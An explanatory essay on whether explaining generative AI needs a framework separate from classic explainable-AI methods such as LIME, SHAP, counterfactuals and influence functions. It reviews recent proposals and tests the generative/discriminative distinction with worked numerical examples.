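# Does Explaining Generative AI Need Its Own Framework?

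## What explainable AI was built to explain

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It is needed because modern systems such as neural networks learn how to turn an input into an output from data, rather than following rules written by programmers. What a network learns is stored as millions or billions of numerical settings called parameters, and nobody can read a reason directly off those numbers. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" in terms that a human can understand. That definition would fit almost any AI system, but researchers designed the field's best-known methods mainly for models that assign a label or a score.

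### Models that label and models that generate

A discriminative model predicts a label or score from an input. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, give the example of a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs. For each photograph, it returns probabilities for "cat" and "dog" that add up to 100%. If X stands for the photograph and Y for the label, the network has learned P(Y|X), the probability of the label given the photograph. Finding a boundary between the two groups of photographs is enough for this, and a network can do that without learning what a cat looks like in enough detail to draw one.

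A generative model represents the distribution of the data themselves, such as texts or images, so a user can draw new examples from it. The large language models behind chatbots are the most familiar case. As Feldkamp and colleagues note, classic Bayesian networks already modelled the joint probability P(X,Y) and could in principle both predict and generate; the recent jump in ability comes from deep learning and scale. The line between predictive and generative models is also blurry, since a language model generates text by making a long series of predictions.

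Those predictions concern tokens, the short pieces of text a language model processes, such as a common word, part of a rare one or a punctuation mark. The user supplies a prompt, the text for the model to continue or answer. The model then computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

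The system usually picks each token by sampling, which means drawing it at random according to the probabilities. If a model gives "sunny" a probability of 0.6, "cold" 0.3 and "strange" 0.1 after the words "The weather today is", sampling will yield "cold" about three times in ten. Because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, one early difference can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the system favours the more likely tokens. At temperature T, the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "sunny" rises to 0.78 and "strange" falls to 0.02. At 2, "sunny" falls to 0.47 and "strange" rises to 0.19. As T approaches zero, the chance of picking the most probable token approaches one.

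Many image generators are diffusion models, which create images from noise. Training adds random noise to a real picture in small steps until nothing recognisable remains. In the widely used variant that Schneider (2024) describes in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, each step slightly shrinks the values of the previous picture and adds fresh noise from a bell curve. The network learns to reverse these steps one at a time. To make a new image, the system starts with pure random noise and applies the learned denoising step repeatedly until a picture emerges. Different starting noise generally leads to a different picture. To let the user influence the result, text-to-image systems also feed an encoded version of the prompt into the process, which steers the denoising towards a picture that matches the words.

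### The main kinds of explanation

Some explanations are local and concern a single output, while others are global and concern a model's behaviour in general. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) also separates models that people can understand by design, such as small decision trees, from post-hoc methods, which researchers apply to a model after training. Most XAI techniques are post-hoc. Many are also model-agnostic, which means they require only that someone can feed inputs to the model and observe its outputs.

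Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to an output. One of the most influential methods is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain why a classifier gave a text a certain label, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original and allowing only a limited number of words to carry a weight. The words' weights in this sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g (here, the weighted sum) that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the classifier f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the input x, and Ω penalises complexity.

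Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not been trained on. LIME gave high weights to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the classifier relied on such words. Ribeiro and colleagues also noted a limit of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of image patches cannot explain why, because the tone covers the whole image.

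A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all approximate a model's output as a base value plus one number per feature. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of setting those numbers meets three conditions. First, the base value and the numbers must add up to the model's actual output. Second, a missing feature must receive zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, its number must not fall. The numbers that meet these conditions are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP.

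A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all combinations of the other features. With n features, and v(S) for the model's output when it has only the set of features S, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds to the set. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

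Take a classifier that scores loan applications from two features, income and debt. For one applicant it gives 0.2 with neither feature, 0.5 with income only, 0.3 with debt only and 0.8 with both. Two features can enter in two orders:

| Order of entry | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
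| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Income receives 0.4 and debt 0.2, which sum to the total change of 0.6. Alone, income would have added 0.3 and debt 0.1. The remaining 0.2 comes from their combination, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them.

Most models cannot run with the income left blank, so calculating Shapley values requires deciding what "without income" means. Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output given the known features. To simplify the calculation, they often treat the features as independent of one another, which income and debt rarely are. The number of combinations doubles with every added feature and passes a million at twenty, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations. The subtractions in the table are possible only because the classifier's output is a single number.

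A loan applicant who learns that income contributed 0.4 still does not know what to do about a refusal. Counterfactual explanations address this by giving a minimal change to the input that would have changed the outcome. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant can act on this or contest it without the bank disclosing anything about the inside of its model. The paper adds that the smallest change is not always the most useful, since some facts about a person cannot change, and that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than a single one.

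Another kind of explanation traces an output to training examples. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a prediction would change if one example were missing from the training data. Retraining the model once for every example would take far too long. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, instead estimate the change by calculating how the model's parameters would shift if that example counted slightly more or less. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Koh and Liang checked their estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by removing each of the 500 most influential examples in turn and retraining. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.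 The mathematics assumes a training problem with a single best solution, which deep networks do not have, but the estimates remained informative in their tests on a small neural network.

Finally, researchers study model internals, the intermediate quantities that a network computes between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which internal computations produce a behaviour. Concept-based methods link internal activity to ideas that people recognise, often with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express the activity as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These approaches now make up a large part of the field. For *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 XAI papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based explanation was a topic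 of 31% of them, mechanistic interpretability of 19%, feature attribution of 18% and attribution to training data of 2%. Feature attribution may be more common in practice than in these papers, since 70.6% of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom the same team surveyed had used it in a recent project. The sample was small and self-selected, so it gives only a rough picture.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

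Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflated the two, and an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much they can differ. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When it mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. This is an absurd account of how wolves differ from huskies, but it correctly describes how the classifier told them apart. Before seeing such explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the model; afterwards 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

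The opposite case is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. The judge cannot detect this fault by reading the explanation, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all.

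Erasure, a common test that needs no human judges, involves deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. As Nauta and colleagues discuss, deletion can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the output may then change because the input is strange. Jacovi and Goldberg reject the search for perfect faithfulness, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given task or type of input. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models.

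### How the field formed

Early AI was easier to explain. Programs that reasoned by logical rules could print a trace of their inference steps, and engineers built explanations from it. Nauta and colleagues credit the term XAI to van Lent and colleagues, who described a chain of reasoning from a user's order to the system's behaviour. Machine learning then produced models that performed much better but left no readable trace. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, responded with a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that cited LIME as a promising example. The programme began in May 2017, the same month Lundberg and Lee released SHAP. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) illustrates the programme's aim with a network that outputs "This is a cat (p = 0.93)" and an improved version that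 also lists the cat's fur, whiskers and claws.

DARPA's programme covered more than classifiers. Half of its test problems concerned autonomous systems that choose actions, such as simulated drones, and DARPA listed generative models among the techniques that might make AI easier to explain. Classification still dominated the research that followed. Among 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, Nauta and colleagues found that 63% dealt with classification and 64% were about explaining a single prediction.

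The AI systems that most people now use write essays, draw pictures and carry out tasks. Schneider has proposed a research programme called GenXAI for explaining them. Do these systems need their own framework for explanation, or is it enough to adapt the methods that researchers developed to explain labels and scores?

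## The case for a separate framework and the views opposed to it

On the separate-framework view, generative systems are a distinct object of explanation and need their own theory. On the extension view, existing methods are enough once researchers adapt them. On a mixed view, generative systems raise some new questions, but researchers can answer them largely with methods they already share. Many authors do not say which view they hold, and some move between views within one paper.

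### Why generative systems may be harder to explain

Schneider gives eight reasons why explanation is harder for generative AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Google do not release the internals and training data of their most widely used models, which rules out many XAI methods. The systems are large and assembled from many sources. One company may train a general-purpose model, another may adjust it, and the product may use a search engine or a code interpreter. The outputs are complex, since producing an image involves many choices and assigning a label involves only one. Users often arrive at an output through several exchanges with the system, so an explanation may have to cover how each side influenced the other. The users are more varied than those of a specialised classifier. Researchers struggle to score an explanation automatically when they cannot easily score the output itself.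 The last two reasons are that a model's explanations of its own output can contain invented facts and faulty reasoning, and that they can be offensive.

Several of these reasons also apply to some classifiers. A bank can keep its credit-scoring model secret, and a classifier can have billions of parameters. Only the complex outputs, the exchange with the user and the self-written explanations depend on generation. Even these might make explanation harder without making it a different kind of task.

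Schneider derives requirements for explanations from these difficulties and presents eight of them as "novel and emerging". That phrase can include older ideas that have become more important, and Schneider points to earlier work on most of the eight.

| Requirement | What it asks for | What Schneider traces to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Explanations that help people check an output | The effort it takes to understand an explanation |
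| Lineage | A record of the data, algorithms and processes behind an output, and of who supplied them | Tracing outputs to data; the question of who supplied the data or model had received little attention |
| Interactivity and personalisation | Explanations that users can question and adjust | Both ideas; generative AI multiplies the things a user might want explained |
| Dynamic explanations | Automatic choice of which properties of an output to explain | Nothing |
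| Costs | Attention to what explanations cost the provider | The cost of building XAI; the new risk is that competitors train their own models on the explanations |
| Alignment criteria | Helpful, honest and harmless explanations | Helpfulness overlaps with plausibility and honesty with faithfulness; harmlessness had received less attention |
| Security | Explanations that do not help attackers or reveal secrets | Nothing |
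| Uncertainty | A clear indication of how far to trust an output | Some work on explaining uncertainty, and on overconfident image classifiers |

Only dynamic explanations and security remain without a stated precedent. An attribution map is static in Schneider's sense, because it assigns a relevance score to every pixel of every image. A dynamic explanation might discuss the tone of one text and ignore the tone of the next, depending on what is most surprising about each. The need for such explanations does arise from the complexity of generated outputs, as nobody could take in an explanation of every detail. The case for security is weaker. Schneider cites a study in which people negotiating a price with a language model asked for its decision criteria and used the answer to get a better deal, but a loan applicant who learned a classifier's criteria could exploit them in much the same way.

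Schneider accepts that older methods can be extended. The paper sorts techniques into four families used in earlier surveys, and it includes classical methods that need little change. In the research agenda, Schneider calls for more "porting" of older techniques to large models, mainly by reducing the computation they need. Schneider also identifies a gap, having found no technique that aimed to explain a whole interaction between a user and a system. GenXAI is therefore a programme with new priorities, and it is compatible with all three views.

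### What researchers have done so far

*Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a systematic review from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, goes further and argues that generative systems need a distinct theory. In April 2025 the reviewers searched six academic databases for peer-reviewed work published since 2020 and found 261 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they kept 63, of which 18 were reviews and 45 were primary studies that applied or tested explanation techniques.

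Most of the 18 reviews conclude that research relies too heavily on methods from before generative AI, but they differ on the remedy. Some recommend adapting tools such as SHAP, while others recommend entirely new approaches. Among the primary studies, modified versions of older methods were most common, followed by unmodified older methods. New methods, such as Concept Lens, were rare. Concept Lens maps directions in an image generator's internal representation that correspond to recognisable changes in the picture.

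This pattern could mean that the older methods work, but the Jyväskylä reviewers see it as "conceptual borrowing" by a field that lacks anything better. They are right that popularity does not show that the methods are adequate. However, few of the studies measured adequacy, so the reviewers' evidence cannot settle the question. Many studies reported figures such as accuracy, which describe the model's performance and not the quality of the explanation, and the reviewers cite 13 studies with techniques that nobody had evaluated.

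The sample is also limited by the search, which required a term such as "explainable AI" or "XAI" together with "generative AI" or a close variant. A paper on the "interpretability" of "large language models" could match neither term, and much of the research on model internals uses that vocabulary. New methods may therefore be less rare than the review suggests, and the reviewers acknowledge that they may have missed related work under other names. Some of the 45 studies also explain classifications. One applies LIME and SHAP to a language model that detects cyber-harassment, and another uses heatmaps to show how a detector separates real images from generated ones. Open-ended output cannot be the reason for any shortcomings of older methods in these cases.

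One of the review's findings counts against a single framework for all generative AI. The reviewers classify 28 techniques as specific to generative systems and 43 as more widely usable (their percentages do not match these counts), but none of the 28 works across all kinds of generative model. For example, techniques for exploring the internal representations of image generators rarely transfer to language models. If generative models differ this much, "generative" may be too broad a category for one theory.

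The reviewers' theoretical argument does not depend on these counts. They argue that older methods assume a nearly deterministic link between input and output, with stable boundaries between decisions. Generative models instead sample from a probability distribution. They say an explanation should therefore show how the model's internal representations and random choices produce a range of plausible outputs, not only justify one of them.

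To organise this idea, the reviewers propose a "GenAI Explainability Triangle" with three corners. Generative mechanism transparency is how much a system reveals about how it produces outputs, including its sampling and any documents it retrieves. User-centred interpretability is how well the intended audience can understand and use an explanation. Evaluation fidelity is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's behaviour. The reviewers expect trade-offs between the corners, which they associate with developers, end users and regulators respectively.

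The review describes the Triangle inconsistently. The introduction says the article does not aim to propose a new explanatory model or theory. A later section calls the Triangle "a formal model" and then, a few paragraphs later, an analytical framework "rather than" a formal explanatory model. The conclusion calls it a conceptual synthesis without operational metrics, which is the most accurate description. The Triangle has no equations and no way to measure its corners, and the reviewers have not tested how the corners interact in working systems.

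A larger problem is that none of the three corners is specific to generation. A bank can reveal more or less about how its credit classifier works, applicants may or may not understand the explanations, and the explanations may or may not match the actual calculation. Evaluation fidelity is close to what XAI researchers already call faithfulness. The claim that an explanation must cover a family of possible outputs is more distinctive, but it could be true even if the Triangle is not useful.

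### The argument as a whole

Schneider, the Jyväskylä reviewers and researchers who study AI agents each supply parts of a longer argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A generated output has many parts, and someone might ask about any of them.
2. Chance helps to determine the output, so the same prompt can produce different results.
3. The content comes from latent representations, the model's internal numerical codes, and not from explicit features of the input.
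4. Training data and retrieved documents shape the output.
5. The behaviour of many systems unfolds over a series of steps.
6. People ask different questions about generated outputs than about labels.
7. Therefore, researchers cannot extend older XAI to generative systems.

All six premises could be true and the conclusion still false. The premises describe how generative systems differ from classifiers, but the conclusion also requires that existing methods cannot be adapted to handle those differences. Methods can clearly be adapted to some differences. Photographs and texts have different parts, for example, so LIME hides patches of an image but deletes words from a text. A method's failure on a generative system also does not prove that generation is the cause, because methods can fail on classifiers too. LIME, for instance, cannot explain why a classifier labels a sepia photograph "retro".

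The six premises also differ in how well they separate generative systems from classifiers. Latent representations are a poor way to separate them, because a neural network that sorts cats from dogs also works through internal numerical codes. Training data shape classifiers too, which is why Koh and Liang could develop influence functions for them. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Usable XAI*, identify a more plausible difference. Large language models store a great deal of knowledge in their parameters, so an explanation based only on the prompt may miss much of what produced the answer.

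The premise about steps has good support, but for a different boundary. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, study agents, systems in which a language model pursues a goal through repeated actions such as searching a database. They write a run as a trajectory

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

where sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ is its action and oₜ is what it observes afterwards. People investigating a failed run want to know why the agent chose a certain tool, or why it carried an early mistake forward. In the team's experiments, feature attribution could indicate which kinds of behaviour tended to accompany success, but it did not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run.

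Chaduvula and colleagues, however, draw the line between static and agentic systems. A system is static if people judge it by a single output, even if the model takes many internal steps to compute it. By this definition, a chatbot answering one question is static, like the cat-and-dog classifier. The simulated drones in DARPA's programme would be agentic, whether or not they contained a generative model. Zhu, Gandhi and Joshi (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, likewise call for techniques designed specifically for agents, but their reasons do not apply to every generative system.

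Chaduvula and colleagues also write that older methods "must be adapted" to agents, which assumes that they can be. They suggest that an attribution score for one step becomes informative when it comes with a list of the actions available at that step and the information the choice depended on. Researchers would then need a way to combine these explanations of single steps into one of the whole run.

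Many-part outputs, chance and users' questions offer clearer contrasts with classifiers. The remaining disagreement is about whether adaptation can deal with them.

### Extending the existing methods

Few researchers explicitly argue that existing methods suffice. Support for the extension view comes mostly from people who adapted an older method and applied it to a generative model.

The main obstacle to using existing methods such as LIME and SHAP on generative models is that they need a numerical output. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes one solution, in a software library that already offered these methods for other models. The user chooses a continuation, such as "playing golf, hiking, and cooking", and the library measures how much each part of the prompt contributed to it. The available techniques include LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values.

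Some services return only text, without the probabilities behind it. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) addresses this with scalarizers, functions that turn a generated output into one number. A scalarizer could score how closely a new summary resembles the original summary. An algorithm similar to LIME or SHAP can then remove parts of the input and record how the score changes, as it would for a classifier.

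Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) state the reasoning most directly in *CELL your Model*. They accept that a language model has "no class prediction to explain", but argue that a contrastive explanation, which shows why one result occurred and not another, needs only a scoring function that means something to the user. Their method searches for a slightly different prompt that would have led to a reply that is less preferable than the original or contradicts it. This has the same structure as Wachter and colleagues' loan example, with a contradictory reply in place of a granted loan.

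One can also accept several premises of the opposing argument and still extend an older kind of method. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) describes open-ended, high-dimensional outputs as a substantial challenge for interpretability, and addresses it with a local, model-agnostic method for both language models and image editing.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a theoretical defence of shared methods. It compares three ways of explaining a model's output, by the features of the input, by the training data and by the model's internal components. Separate research communities developed these approaches, but the paper shows that all three rely on the same few techniques. For example, LIME deletes words from the input and fits a weighted sum to predict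 how the output changes. Datamodels fits the same kind of sum after removing training examples and retraining the model, and COAR fits one for the network's components. There are also versions of Shapley values for all three approaches.

This is good evidence that a new target of explanation does not automatically require new mathematics. It is weaker evidence about generation, because Zhang and colleagues begin with an output f(x) that is ready for attribution and do not discuss how an essay becomes such an output. They also acknowledge that some methods lie outside their scheme, including those based on sparse autoencoders. This exception matters because much recent XAI research concerns concepts inside models.

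Working software is similarly limited as evidence. It shows that researchers can compute a score for a generated text, but what the score explains depends on what it measures. Someone who asks why a story is so gloomy will learn little from knowing which input words made its exact wording more probable. A scalarizer (a function that turns a text into a number) for gloominess might help, if it measures gloominess well.

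### Shared methods and new questions

Wu and colleagues hold a version of the mixed view. They write that many methods for classifiers do not apply directly to text generation, because a classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels while a language model can express the same judgement in endless ways. They address this by treating each word of the answer as a separate classification.

For a prompt of N words and an answer of M words, an existing attribution method gives a score aₙ,ₘ to each pair of prompt word n and answer word m. The simplest overall score for a prompt word is its average across the answer:

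aₙ = (1/M) Σₘ aₙ,ₘ.

But the scores for different answer words are not directly comparable. Function words such as "the" often receive much larger scores than more meaningful words, so Wu and colleagues rescale the scores before combining them. In their example, a user asks who was president of France in 1250, and the model answers that there was none. The scores link "There was no" mainly to "Who" and "president" in the question, and they link the date in the answer to the date in the question.

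The same team tested whether such scores contain useful information. They gave a language model paragraphs with questions about them and used attribution to select the sentences it rated most influential for each answer. A second model then used the answer and those sentences to predict whether the answer was correct. Its AUC, the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen correct answer above an incorrect one, was 0.72, compared with 0.63 when it was given the full paragraph and 0.73 when it was given sentences that people had marked as relevant. The test set contained only about 190 examples. The result suggests that an adapted method can find relevant evidence for a generated answer, though not that the method faithfully describes how the model arrived at that answer.

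Wu and colleagues also explain how word-by-word attribution can mislead. Suppose a model has called a film review positive, and deleting a word from the prompt makes the exact wording of that answer less likely. The model may now be more likely to write that the audience thinks the movie is great, in which case the attribution score is large even though the verdict has not changed. They suggest measuring meaning instead, which would still be an adaptation of an existing method. For random variation and stored knowledge, they expect new "explanation paradigms", such as explaining how uncertain a model is or which piece of knowledge an answer came from. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) similarly describes counterfactuals as needing "rethinking and extending" for generative systems.

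Other researchers see the novelty in the form of the explanation. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) note that explanations of single outputs build on many techniques from earlier models. They regard users' ability to ask a language model follow-up questions in ordinary language as new, though the explanations it gives may have no basis in fact. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose a research method based on such conversations. The model would adapt its explanations to what the user already understands, helping the user predict and understand the model better. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internals without its cooperation, and concede that their method is less suitable when a model might be deceptive.

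These proposals give weaker support to a separate framework than they may seem to, because a new way of delivering explanations does not show that generative systems are a new kind of thing to explain. A language model can also explain other models. Schneider describes a system in which a language model turns people's questions about another machine learning model into standard operations, such as finding its most important features. The conversational format is new, but the model being explained can be an ordinary classifier.

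### Three tests of distinctness

The argument for a separate framework depends on its missing premise, which three tests can help assess. Each test requires a fair comparison. If a large, secret language model seems harder to explain than a small, public classifier, the cause may be size or secrecy, so a classifier of similar size and openness is a better comparison.

The question test is whether people have questions about generative systems that have no counterpart for classifiers. "Which words in the prompt led to this sentence?" does have a counterpart, because replacing "sentence" with "label" gives a standard XAI question. "Why did the same prompt produce a different answer this time?" is a better candidate, since an ordinary classifier returns the same probabilities for the same input.

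The standard test concerns what makes an explanation correct. For a classifier's decision, the standard is faithfulness. If the Jyväskylä reviewers are right, generated text needs a different standard, because an explanation must be faithful to the output and also account for other texts the model could have produced. If faithfulness were only harder to measure for generated text, the standard would be the same.

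By the method test, a technique reduces to an older one if researchers can obtain it by changing only what counts as a part of the input, how they remove that part, or which number represents the output. Attribution with a scalarizer reduces in this way, but the conversations that Kim and colleagues propose do not obviously do so. A reduction should also preserve what the user wanted to know, since researchers can turn almost any output into a number if losing information does not matter.

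If generative systems pass none of these tests, the extension view is correct. If they raise a new question that existing methods can answer by the usual standard, that supports the mixed view. Defending the separate-framework view requires showing that central questions about generative systems need both a different standard of correctness and methods that can't be reduced to existing ones.

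## Where the line between generative and discriminative falls

Comparing generative systems with classifiers requires a way to tell them apart. Statistics has a precise distinction, but most people have a different one in mind when they talk about generative AI.

### The formal distinction

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared two ways of learning to classify. A discriminative classifier models p(y|x), as the cat-and-dog network does, or learns a direct map from inputs to labels. A generative classifier models the joint probability p(x,y) and obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

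p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′),

where the sum runs over all possible labels y′. The rule compares how probable the input would be under each label, weighted by how common that label is. Other generative models do without labels and represent only p(x), the distribution of the data.

Whether a model is generative or discriminative depends on what its training optimises, so models of the same form can fall on either side. Ng and Jordan pair naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats features as independent once the label is known, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. Both can filter spam by checking which words an email contains. If "prize" occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of other mail, naive Bayes adds log(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0, to the evidence for spam. Logistic regression also adds one number per word, but training chooses the numbers that best separate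 the two kinds of email. With enough data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes, though naive Bayes can get close to its own final error rate with far fewer examples. In both cases, someone who wants to know why the filter blocked an email can read a list of word scores.

A naive Bayes spam filter is a generative classifier, but it isn't usually called generative AI. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, describe code completion and reasoning with language models as "a discriminative approach", because the model receives a context x and draws an answer y from p(y|x). By that standard, a chatbot answering a prompt is discriminative too. *On Discriminative vs. Generative classifiers* (2026), which has the same main title as Ng and Jordan's paper, uses the terms differently again. Its generative classifier is a multimodal language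 model that identifies an action by writing out the label in several tokens, while its discriminative classifier uses the internal representation of a single learned token.

### A classifier at every step

Language models are hard to place because they classify and generate at once. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

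p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂|x₁) × … × p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

If there is a prompt, every term also depends on it. Suppose a model writes exactly two tokens, starting with "Good" or "Bad" and ending with "morning" or "news":

| Text | First token | Second token, given the first | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good morning | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Good news | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Bad morning | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
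| Bad news | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Each step of text generation is a classification over the vocabulary, and Wu and colleagues treated it that way. LIME or SHAP can therefore explain why a model gave "morning" a probability of 0.7 after "Good".

The model's distribution over whole texts has properties that no single step reveals. "Good morning" is the most probable text, but "news" is the more probable ending, with a probability of 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.54. The model doesn't calculate this total when it generates text. Calculating it requires adding the probabilities of alternative texts, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion two-token texts. The chain rule therefore supports the extension view for questions about one token, but it does not reduce every question about a text to a question about its tokens.

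### Hard cases

Suppose a user asks a language model whether an email is spam, and software compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the software rescales them to 0.75 and 0.25 and ignores the remaining 0.2, which the model assigned to other first tokens such as "Probably". The system is now a binary classifier. The same model can then write a letter of complaint to the sender. Its parameters, architecture and training have not changed, so these alone cannot account for any new difficulty in explaining the letter.

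An image generator can also serve as a classifier. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, took a photograph of a dog, added known noise and had a diffusion model predict that noise, once with the caption "Samoyed dog" and once with "Great Pyrenees dog". They repeated this with different noise and chose the caption with the lowest average error:

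chosen caption = argmin over c of the average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, c)‖²,

where ε is the noise added, xₜ the noisy picture and ε̂ the model's prediction. With no further training, the image generator Stable Diffusion reached 87.3% accuracy on a test of pet breeds, though each picture took 18 seconds. The error for one caption varied widely with the noise, so the team used the same noise for every caption to get a steadier comparison. This method produces a label, but chance affects its calculation. Randomness is therefore not confined to systems that write or draw.

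Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, worked in the opposite direction. A neural classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" give 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference matters. Grathwohl and colleagues used the unused overall level of the scores to represent how probable the picture itself is. With f(x)[y] for the score of label y, they define

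p(x,y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the total probability one. Dividing by p(x) gives back the usual label probabilities, so every such classifier contains a generative model on paper. In an ordinary classifier that model is of little use, since training on labels does nothing to set the overall level. The team therefore trained networks on both the pictures and the labels. One reached 92.9% accuracy on a standard set of small images, against 95.8% for a conventional classifier, and could also generate new images. A classifier's architecture does not prevent it from generating.

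Machine translation is generative in the everyday sense but can be discriminative in the formal one. A system that learns to translate from pairs of sentences models p(y|x), where x is the original and y the translation, so it is formally discriminative however long the translation is. Yet Feldkamp and colleagues list as generative the type of network they associate with translation. In the same table, they list one family of methods for learning to choose actions (Q-learning) as discriminative and another (policy gradients) as generative. Discriminative systems can also produce outputs with many parts, as in image segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel.

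An image generator with no prompt is the case least like a classifier. Diffusion models can work without a prompt, and then they represent p(x) alone. The only input to each picture is random noise. A method could score each value in that noise, but people couldn't interpret the scores, so an explanation has to draw on the training data, the model's internals or the role of chance. A short prompt helps only a little, because "a dog" can explain why a picture contains a dog but not why the dog is asleep.

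### Are generative classifiers easier to explain?

Generative classifiers allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can change the training objective and keep the form of the output. Li, Kumar and Pathak did this with a language model that classified online comments as toxic or non-toxic. For the generative version, they put a label marker at the start of each training comment and trained the model to predict the words that followed. To classify a new comment, they checked which marker made its words more probable. They compared this model with a network of the same size and architecture that learned to predict the label directly.

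The discriminative version was more accurate overall, at 91.4% against 79.8%. But on the group of comments where each version did worst, the generative one scored 61.4% and the discriminative one 35.7%. Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the difference to shortcuts, which are features that usually appear with a label in the training data but are not what the label is about. A discriminative model can stop learning once a shortcut gives the right answer for most examples, but a generative model still has to account for the rest of the input.

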